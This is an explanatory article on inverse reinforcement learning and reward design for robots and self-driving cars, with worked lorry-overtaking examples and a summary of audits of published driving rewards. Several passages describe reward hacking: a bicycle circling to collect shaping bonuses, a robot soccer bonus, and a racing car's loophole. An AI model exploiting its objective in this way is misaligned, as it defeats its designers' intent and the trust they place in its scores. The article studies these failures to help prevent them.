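# Inverse reinforcement learning in robotics, games and self-driving vehicles, and why their rewards are hard to write

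## Reward functions and how they are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out a reward function from examples of behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes that rule, and a program learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. IRL instead starts from recordings of a person or another program doing the task well, and searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is good or probable. Some engineers work with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

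Some tasks come with a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Cleaning a table or driving to work has no such rule. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that rewards are hard to design and that a robot can exploit a careless one in undesirable ways. They add that an expert can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily than encode it. This argument for learning from demonstrations is weaker where a task already has a real score. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, doubts that learning from observation makes sense in finance, where costs and rewards are grounded in actual things. Robots, complex games and cars mostly lack such a ready-made reward, because good behaviour there serves many aims at once.

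### One driving scene

A car is following a slow lorry along a two-lane road. The *state* at each moment includes the speeds of the car and the lorry, the gap between them, the car's position in its lane and any oncoming traffic. The driver chooses an *action*, such as braking, holding back or pulling out, and the state changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is the rule that the driver, or a program, uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, such as those in the ten seconds it takes the car to pull out, pass and pull back in.

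The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every step of that trajectory, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards. Many formulas also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step before it arrives. A good policy has a high return, which can mean accepting low rewards for a while. A car that pulls out to overtake gets low rewards for a few seconds, because it is on the wrong side of the road, but higher rewards over the next ten kilometres.

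What should the numbers be? The driver wants to arrive soon, not to crash, and not to throw the passengers about. In multi-objective reinforcement learning the reward is a vector with one component for each objective, as Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it. But two vectors often have no obvious order: one trajectory is quicker, the other safer. The usual way out is a weighted sum,

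reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … ,

where each f is a *feature*, a measured quantity such as speed, jerk or distance to the car ahead, and each w is a *weight* that says how much the feature counts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only delay and risk matter and that the driver has three options. Staying behind the lorry has delay 2 and risk 0. An ordinary overtake has delay 1 and risk 1. A tight overtake, squeezed in ahead of an oncoming car, has delay 0 and risk 3. If the weight of delay is fixed at −1, the ordinary overtake has the highest reward when the weight of risk is between −0.5 and −1. If the weight of risk is closer to zero, the tight overtake has the highest reward, and if it is below −1, staying behind the lorry does. To avoid both reckless and uselessly cautious driving, the engineer has to choose a weight from a range whose ends differ by a factor of two.

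Nothing outside the problem determines that range. Delay is measured in seconds, jerk in metres per second cubed and clearance in metres, and no physical law or market price converts one into another. Even the size of a weight means little by itself, since an engineer who switches from seconds to minutes must multiply the weight of delay by 60 to keep the same reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case, a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that reduces the speed difference to the nearby car and −1 for one that increases it. This rewards matching speeds but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so the designer adds terms, and each new term needs a weight against all the others. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use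 driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims.

### Reward shaping

Sparse rewards can also make learning slow. A program rewarded only for arriving home may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards for behaviour that looks helpful. This practice, called reward shaping, often changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

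Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this enough times, it collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball adds up until it outweighs the reward for scoring. These are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores highly on the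 written reward in a way its designer did not intend.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each move from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. When γ = 1, the potential is like height on a hill, and the bonus for each step is the height gained or lost. The bonuses around a loop therefore sum to zero, and the total for a whole run depends only on where it began and ended. In general, let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding the bonus F lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

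A designer who rewards the car for edging out from behind the lorry to look past must penalise it by the same amount for tucking back in, or the car will weave. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the MDP. Their result guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy under the original reward. If that reward undervalued risk, the shaped reward does too, and shaping speeds up the learning of the wrong behaviour.

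### Copying the driver

An engineer with recordings of good driving could do without a reward function. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each state, as an ordinary problem of predicting outputs from inputs. This can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a neural network learned to map 30-by-32-pixel camera images to steering decisions. The network had one hidden layer of five units, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

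The weakness of cloning is that errors compound. Suppose the clone drifts slightly towards the centre line while following the lorry. The human driver never let that happen, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car half over the line, and the clone has to guess its next action. A bad guess takes the car into an even less familiar situation. If the clone makes ten decisions a second and slips once in a thousand, then over ten seconds it makes an average of 0.1 bad decisions when it recovers from every slip at once, but about 4.9 when it never recovers. Over twenty seconds without recovery, the average is about 19, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of bad decisions. This is the worst case, since a car on a real road can recover from many slips, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still lists *covariate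 shift*, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the system gets into, among the field's longstanding challenges.

A reward function also gives a number to being half over the line, so a planner can compare ways of getting back. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. On a wet road, for example, a driver has the same aims but needs different actions to achieve them. Both advantages depend on the inferred reward being right in situations the demonstrations did not cover, which is a demanding requirement. IRL also usually takes more computation than cloning. Cloning is one round of supervised training, whereas most IRL methods have to repeatedly find the best behaviour for a candidate reward, compare it with the demonstrations and adjust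 the reward.

### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP). They hoped the solution could be used to find out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising, and to build machines that acquire a skill from an expert. They began by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large, and it always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

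So an IRL method needs a rule for picking one reward from the set. Ng and Russell's rule, as Rawat and Rust summarise it, was to choose the reward under which the expert's return beats that of every alternative policy by the largest margin. This is reasonable for a flawless expert, but the driver behind the lorry overtakes on most days, hangs back on some, and occasionally squeezes through a gap she should have left alone. No single reward makes all three choices the clear winner. Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy whose average feature totals equal the expert's, but many different mixtures of policies have the same totals, and their method had no rule for choosing among them.

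### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by predicting probabilities instead of a single best choice. They developed the method to model taxi drivers' routes, and much of later IRL builds on it.

Write τ for a trajectory and f(τ) for its feature totals, which for the lorry are total delay and total risk. Let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The aim is a probability P(τ) for every possible trajectory such that the model's average totals agree with the driver's:

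Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃.

Countless distributions do this. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). It is the most spread-out distribution that still matches the features, so it contains no preference that the features did not force on it. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint (a vector w for the feature totals, and a number λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1) and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

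−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0.

Hence log P(τ) equals w·f(τ) plus a constant, or

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers have become the weights of a reward function, and w·f(τ) is the reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

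What remains is to find w. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to a weight is the model's own expected total for that feature. So

gradient = demonstrated features − expected features.

If the model takes more risk than the driver did, the gradient for risk is negative and the weight on risk goes down. The fitting stops when the model's features match the driver's on average. If each action has only one possible outcome, the function being maximised has a single peak, so the fitting can't get stuck at a lower one. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a model that matches them earns as much of that reward on average as she does, whatever her true weights are.

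Maximum entropy divides probability among whole trajectories, which affects how likely each manoeuvre is. If all three manoeuvres had equal reward, and the driver decided first whether to pull out and then how tightly to pass, maximum entropy would give each manoeuvre a probability of one third. A model that divides probability separately at each decision would give one half to staying and a quarter to each kind of overtake, only because overtaking involves a second decision. Ziebart and colleagues make the same point with three routes across a road map.

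The method also has some real restrictions. The sum in Z runs over every possible trajectory, and their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the listing with one backward and one forward sweep over the states, but this requires a list of states short enough to go through and a known rule for how actions change them. (Later methods estimate the sum from samples, or train a discriminator, a network that tells demonstrated behaviour from the system's own.)

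The 2008 model assumes that random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that where this assumption fails, the model is biased towards risk-seeking. Suppose an overtake has a 90% chance of reward −8 and a 10% chance of −30, for an average of −10.2. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, so the bad outcome has almost no weight and the overtake is valued at about −8.1. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the driver's choices. Rawat and Rust show that it is nearly the same as a model that economists had developed independently to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions.

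### The lorry, worked through

Over many trips, the driver in the earlier example might stay behind in 25% of cases, overtake in 70% and overtake tightly in 5%.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Risk | Share of cases | Reward with the fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 2 | 0 | 25% | −9.40 |
| Overtake | 1 | 1 | 70% | −8.37 |
| Overtake tightly | 0 | 3 | 5% | −11.01 |

Her average delay is 0.25 × 2 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.20, and her average risk is 0.70 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.85. With both weights at zero, the model gives each manoeuvre a probability of one third, so its expected delay is 1.00 and its expected risk is 1.33. The gradient is +0.20 for delay and −0.48 for risk, so the first step rewards delay. After one step of that size, the model stays behind 60% of the time and its expected delay rises to 1.51, which makes the next gradient for delay −0.31. The updates continue until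 the model's averages match hers.

With only three options there is a shortcut. Under the model, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference of the two rewards. Writing w₁ for the weight of delay and w₂ for the weight of risk:

log(70/25) = 1.03 = w₂ − w₁

log(5/25) = −1.61 = 3w₂ − 2w₁

The solution is w₁ ≈ −4.70 and w₂ ≈ −3.67. Both weights are negative, so she dislikes both delay and risk. A unit of delay bothers her about as much as 1.28 units of risk, which is the exchange rate nobody could write down beforehand. If we rescale the weights so that delay has weight −1, risk has weight −0.78, which is inside the range of −0.5 to −1 where ordinary overtaking is the best plan.

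The overall size of the weights also matters, because it measures how consistently she follows her own preferences. Doubling both weights would leave the exchange rate unchanged, but the model would then predict that she overtakes normally in 88% of cases and tightly in fewer than 1%.

Suppose she comes to a bend she has never driven, which rules out the tight overtake and raises the risk of an ordinary one from 1 to 2. Staying behind still has reward −9.40, but the reward for overtaking drops to −4.70 − 2 × 3.67 = −12.04, so the model predicts that she stays behind about 93% of the time. A clone that had learned only the proportions in which she chooses between the two manoeuvres would predict that she stays behind in 25 cases out of 95, or 26%.

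The forecast depends on the quality of the features. It assumes that a risk of 2 is exactly twice as bad as a risk of 1, and that somebody scored the bend correctly. Both the scale and the score are human design decisions. If the driver also cared about something nobody measured, such as a passenger who gets carsick, the weights of delay and risk would include its effect.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

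In the example, two ratios determined the two weights. Without the tight overtake, the data would contain only staying and ordinary overtaking, in the same ratio of 25 to 70. That would leave one equation, w₂ − w₁ = 1.03, and every pair of weights with that difference would fit the data perfectly. This is because delay and risk add up to 2 for both manoeuvres, so adding the same amount to both weights raises both rewards equally and changes no choice. Here are three of the infinitely many fits, with what each predicts at the bend.

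| Weight of delay | Weight of risk | Stays behind, old road | Stays behind, at the bend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4.70 | −3.67 | 26% | 93% |
| −1.03 | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| −0.515 | +0.515 | 26% | 18% |

The top row is the earlier cautious driver. The middle row is a driver who is indifferent to risk. The bottom row is a driver who likes risk, so the bend makes this driver keener to overtake. No amount of further data from the old road could distinguish the three. Worse, plain gradient ascent ends up at the bottom row if it starts with both weights at zero, because every step moves the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions. An engineer who ran the standard algorithm on this data would get a reward function that fits the data perfectly but describes a driver who likes risk.

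This is *reward ambiguity*, and it extends well beyond missing options. Rawat and Rust explain that observed choices reveal only the differences in long-run value between actions, not the values themselves. They also point out that the shaping theorem implies ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal behaviour, so behaviour can never show whether the reward included such a term. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because every possible choice of Φ gives a reward that fits them equally well.

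The extra term does no harm as long as the world stays the same, but it causes problems when the learned reward is used in a new setting. Suppose the method has learned one number for pulling out from behind the lorry. That number may include the potential of the state that pulling out led to on a dry road. On ice the same action leads to a different state, but the number stays the same, so the terms no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its observed probability. This always fits perfectly, but it is behavioural cloning in a different notation. For the lorry, the rewards would be log 0.25, log 0.70 and log 0.05, which can't be used to predict what happens at a bend. The fitted weights could predict the bend only because the reward was restricted to a sum of delay and risk.

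Ambiguity also makes it hard to judge how good a learned reward is. Comparing its values with those of the true reward is misleading, even when the true reward is known, because very different values can produce identical behaviour, and a small difference in values can change behaviour. Arora and Doshi recommend letting a system act on the learned reward and measuring how much return it loses under the true one. Outside artificial tests, nobody has the true reward, so people judge the system's behaviour instead.

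### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they deal with the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour when no further information is available. "Best-case" methods take any reward that fits and act on it, which works if that reward is the right one, but several experiments found that it often is not. "Worst-case" methods look for the policy that minimises the greatest possible loss over all the rewards that fit. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss, weighting each reward by a prior.

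In the lorry example, the limits that designers put on the weights can decide what the car does, even when the data are the same. Suppose only staying behind the lorry and ordinary overtaking were ever observed, and a car must now commit to one of them at the bend. If the designers allow any weights between −5 and 5, the greatest loss over the rewards that fit is 6.03 for wrongly staying and 2.94 for wrongly overtaking, so the worst-case rule overtakes. The average rule also overtakes if all the fitting weights count equally. If the designers instead assume that nobody likes delay or risk, and allow only weights between −5 and 0, the greatest loss from staying falls to 1.03 and both rules stay behind the lorry.

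Lazzati and Metelli make a related criticism of a popular prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This prior makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, even though it looks neutral. They construct priors without this bias and prove that the "average" policy comes from planning with a single reward, the centroid (the mean) of a bounded set of rewards that fit. They also derive an explicit formula for this centroid. This gives a principled answer when no other information is available, but it does not recover what the driver wanted. Where the fitting rewards disagree as sharply as they do at the bend, their average may not describe what any driver wants.

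The alternative is to get more information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof from 2021 that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, on the grounds that varied demonstrations are expensive to collect and that reward models pick up accidental patterns when they have only a few. Each source can resolve ambiguities in the other. For example, a passenger who says "there's no hurry" indicates that delay matters little, which the car could not learn from many trips behind the same lorry.

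*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses demonstrators who differ in skill. It rules out rewards that cannot separate the better demonstrators from the worse, and penalises rewards that make actions nobody took look optimal. The penalty would count against the thrill-seeking reward if the driver could have made tight overtakes but never tried one. It could also mislead, since a driver who never braked hard may never have needed to.

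In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot works out which features' importance is unclear from its demonstrations. In the paper's example, a robot arm sees a person carry things past a laptop, sometimes close to it and sometimes not. The person may not care about the distance, or may not have been thinking about the laptop while demonstrating. Most methods assume indifference and give the feature a low weight. This one points the person to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind. In the lorry example, it would ask for a few drives on which a tight overtake was possible, because the driver's choice there would show how much weight they give to risk.

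## Hand-written rewards for driving and their errors

Researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning usually write the reward function by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues assessed such reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023). They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in depth, usually writing to the authors for details missing from the papers.

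They also devised eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Five are for finding outright flaws: unsafe shaping, a wrong order of preference, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes, and missing attributes. The other three are for finding warning signs: redundant attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

### Why driving is hard to score

Knox and colleagues give four reasons why driving rewards are hard to write. A drive has many *attributes*, or outcomes that make it better or worse: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside. Somebody has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road would weigh the attributes differently. Driving customs also vary by region, so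 one reward may not suit every place.

Designers also have no accepted method for judging whether one reward is better than another. They usually train a car on a candidate reward, watch it drive, and guess which term caused the behavior they dislike. Finally, most of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, which is known only at the end. Because this feedback comes so late, designers are tempted to add intermediate rewards, a practice called shaping.

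### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive but often easy to say which of two drives is better. The check on preference order compares the returns of two trajectories that people would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

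Here are the estimated returns for five of the nine. Only the last reward puts the crash below the parked car.

| Main terms of the reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Route completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per metre of progress; −2 for moving fully into the other lane; −0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed in km/h, added ten times a second; −100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
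| Speed in m/s, best at 5; −0.1 per tenth of a second; −10 for a collision | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Up to 1 per tenth of a second for matching a target speed; −1 when the run ends | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| +1 for crossing a junction; −0.01 per fifth of a second; −10 for a collision | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The numbers in the first row come from a 1 km route. Driving half of it adds 500 to the reward, the increase in speed adds 3, and leaving the lane in the crash subtracts 2. Wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002, as much as moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre adds. With the second reward, two steps at 60 km/h add 120, so a fifth of a second of driving outweighs the penalty for hitting a vehicle.

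Completing the route has the highest return in every row, so none of these rewards makes crashing the best plan. The wrong order matters when the car must choose between driving badly and not driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that meets a stationary obstacle blocking its path. If the car is penalized for every step it waits, a long enough wait lowers its return more than driving into the obstacle would. With the third reward in the table, ten seconds is long enough.

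The returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route when they could not find the actual length. One of the seven failing rewards comes from a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with a discount factor. Discounting would not fix the second reward in the table. Its designers multiplied each reward by 0.9 for every tenth of a second of delay, so a crash thirty seconds ahead counts for practically nothing.

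### How many collisions a reward tolerates

A real car doesn't know in advance that it will crash. The check on risk tolerance therefore compares staying parked with a gamble, in which the car completes its route with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. At one value of p, the *indifference point*, the two have the same expected return:

return when parked = p × (return when completed) + (1 − p) × (return when crashed).

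Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing a route has a return of +10, crashing −90 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of completing the route, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. On a 1 km route, if the crash happens halfway, that is one collision every 9.5 km. If the car crashes any less often than that, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

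A penalty of 90 looks severe beside a reward of 10, yet it permits a collision every 9.5 km. Rearranging the equation shows how large the penalty would have to be:

p / (1 − p) = (parked − crashed) / (completed − parked).

The left side is the number of completed trips per crash. It must be about a million for a standard of one collision per million kilometres, so the crash needs a return near −10,000,000 if the other two returns stay the same. Penalizing the car for standing still lowers the safety standard. If the parked car scored −5 instead of 0, the original numbers would give 85/15, or about 5.7 completed trips per crash, which means a collision every 6.2 km.

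Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the two rewards that had passed the preference check. For the junction reward in the table, p is 0.835, so a car that crashed on one crossing in six would score the same on average as one that never set off. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, which makes this one collision every 0.11 km. For the other reward, which is for driving among crowds of pedestrians, the equivalent figure is one collision every 1.02 km.

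For comparison, they took American rates of police-reported collisions by age group and multiplied the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises it. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows a collision every 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times the rate for these drunk teenagers. The comparison is rough, because a simulator can register every contact while the human figures leave out unreported scrapes, but that difference is too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

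### The car that learns not to move

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a large one can stop a car from learning to drive. If a crash scores −10,000,000, a beginner that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of about −1,000,000. Even a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips averages about −90. A parked car scores 0, which is higher than both averages, so the learning algorithm settles on not driving and the car never gets the practice it needs.

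Something like this does happen. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several hand-written rewards in simulated driving, two of which consisted only of a penalty for collisions. With one of the algorithms trained this way, the car barely moved. This only weakly supports the objection, because standing still is optimal under a reward that gives nothing for progress. Another reward, built around smooth driving, is more relevant. Its large safety penalties outweighed the other terms, and the car often drove too cautiously.

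Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car already drives. In the invented example with a crash at −90, a car that crashes on one trip in twenty averages +5 and keeps driving, while one that crashes on one trip in five averages −10 and would score higher by staying parked. The penalty for learning therefore has to grow as the car improves, but the true reward stays the same because it describes the task, which doesn't change.

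Knox and colleagues would set the true collision penalty to match the risk people accept on real roads, and treat any smaller penalty as temporary shaping. Training would begin with a light penalty and raise it step by step to its true value, so that by the end it optimizes the true reward itself. A designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. This approach separates describing good driving from helping a beginner learn it, which the published rewards had mixed together. They did not test it, and list an experimental demonstration among the tasks for later research.

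### Shaping, loopholes and gaps

Their rule for recognising shaping is that a reward should "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". By that standard, 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did. One reward adds 0.5 for every vehicle the car overtakes, so the driver behind the lorry would gain by passing it even if she were in no hurry. Another penalises changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Several penalise distance from the centre of the lane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that this kind of penalty, combined with rewards for safety, can leave a car persistently following slow traffic.

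Any reward with several terms involves trade-offs, and Knox and colleagues use fuel as an example of an acceptable one. Saving fuel can conflict with avoiding a collision, since a car may need to accelerate out of danger. But fuel and collisions both matter in themselves, so if their weights are right, giving up some of one for the other makes the drive better overall. Staying in the centre of the lane doesn't matter in itself, so an algorithm that gives up something valuable to stay there makes the drive worse while raising its score.

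The audit studied ten rewards in depth, including eight of the 13 shaped ones. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues proved for potential-based bonuses. Only one, about cars trained for a racing game, discussed the harm from shaping. It noted that the cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

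That racing car is also the audit's only example of a loophole, its term for reward hacking. To find others, a designer can edit an odd behaviour out of a recorded drive and compare the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, such as cars circling to collect progress rewards, in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had found such loopholes during tuning and patched the reward each time.

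All ten rewards left out at least one attribute on the list of things that make a drive good or bad. They most often included time, collisions and progress. Abouelazm and colleagues later found nine publications whose rewards left out comfort. Training a car on such a reward discourages hard acceleration and jerk only when they affect something else the reward measures.

The opposite mistake is to count one outcome twice. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts a dent in the car's own door under both terms. The designer has to split the terms up and remove only the overlap, because the collision term also covers harm to other people and the repair term also covers ordinary wear.

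Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. These details can change what a reward means. For example, the second reward in the table adds the car's speed at every step. If each step lasted 0.05 seconds instead of 0.1, the half of the route driven before the crash would earn 36,000 instead of 18,000, but the penalty for hitting a vehicle would still be 100.

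### Progress, law and comfort

Even with perfect weights, the designer still has to define the attributes that the weights multiply. Knox and colleagues tried to define three and had trouble with each.

To measure progress, they began with the fraction of the route that the car covers, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels. The value of being dropped somewhere depends on what the passenger can do there. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more by stopping short than someone who wanted a snack, and the car usually can't distinguish between them.

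A reward term for obeying the law is hard to write, even though the law already sets penalties. These include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison, which have no common unit. They also leave out the harm to other people. A designer who adds that harm may count some of it twice, because the collision term already includes it. Someone would also have to encode the traffic laws of every region.

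A driver who brakes safely but late can give a passenger a bad experience. The passenger is frightened because, for a moment, they don't know whether the driver has seen the danger. A reward term for collisions would miss this. Asking for a rating after each ride would catch some of it, but people report their experience unreliably and may not want to answer a survey every time. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers ride again. That is easier to record, but it comes long after the braking and also depends on price and waiting time.

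A weighted sum of attributes may be the wrong form for the reward. If a good trip means arriving *and* not crashing, no amount of progress should make up for a collision, but a weighted sum allows it to. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, based on what people are willing to pay for it, which would at least help with the units. The US Department of Transportation already did this for deaths, which it valued at $11.6 million each in 2020. That is 1.16 million times the value of a ride worth $10 to the passenger, so a ratio as large as the one in the worked example is not absurd. Designers would still need to find a price for frightening a passenger.

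### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had worked in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at the result, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues called this "ill-advised" in their April 2021 preprint. In the milder journal version, they say that the consequences are unexamined, and they accept tuning when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward or when watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

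Booth, Knox and colleagues examined those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward, and then watched 30 people design rewards this way. The participants came from four American research universities and had used or studied reinforcement learning; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, could choose the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward, and would earn $10 for finishing in the top ten.

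The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated creature has 200 steps and scores a point for each one on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Although any of the available algorithms could have learned from a copy of the score, with 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, 97% of participants added shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning.

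For 53% of the final rewards, the policy that scored highest was not the best one for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones, so a participant who tested only on an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

Booth and colleagues traced many of the errors to participants ranking the four conditions by how good each seemed and assigning rewards to match, which 83% of them did. One participant chose 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. With these rewards, the best policy is for the creature to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking seems sensible. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but only 30% of the participants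 mentioned taking this into account. Rewarding a car for its speed at every step is open to the same mistake.

Tuning also tied rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues found that, of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two rankings had almost no correlation. One reward kept the creature fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps of training at 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several therefore favours the algorithm used for tuning.

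This was one toy problem and one hour's work, and a team designing a car's reward would take longer. But Hungry Thirsty has only four numbers to choose, and Booth and colleagues could detect the mistakes because it has a known true score. A driving reward has more terms and no such score to check it against.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Researchers have cited the checks more than they have used them. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but they judged the checks hard to apply. A person must work through them by hand, and nobody can list every bad behaviour that a reward might encourage in real traffic. They called for automatic tests that use generated dangerous scenarios. Most of the rewards they reviewed were still plain sums that gave safety no priority over progress.

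Their review also considers replacing weights with an order of priority, so that a planner compares safety first and uses comfort only to break ties. This avoids penalties in the millions, but it can also keep the car parked, because every drive carries some risk and staying put is always safer. One system they describe deals with this by setting a threshold for each aim, but someone still has to tune the thresholds by hand.

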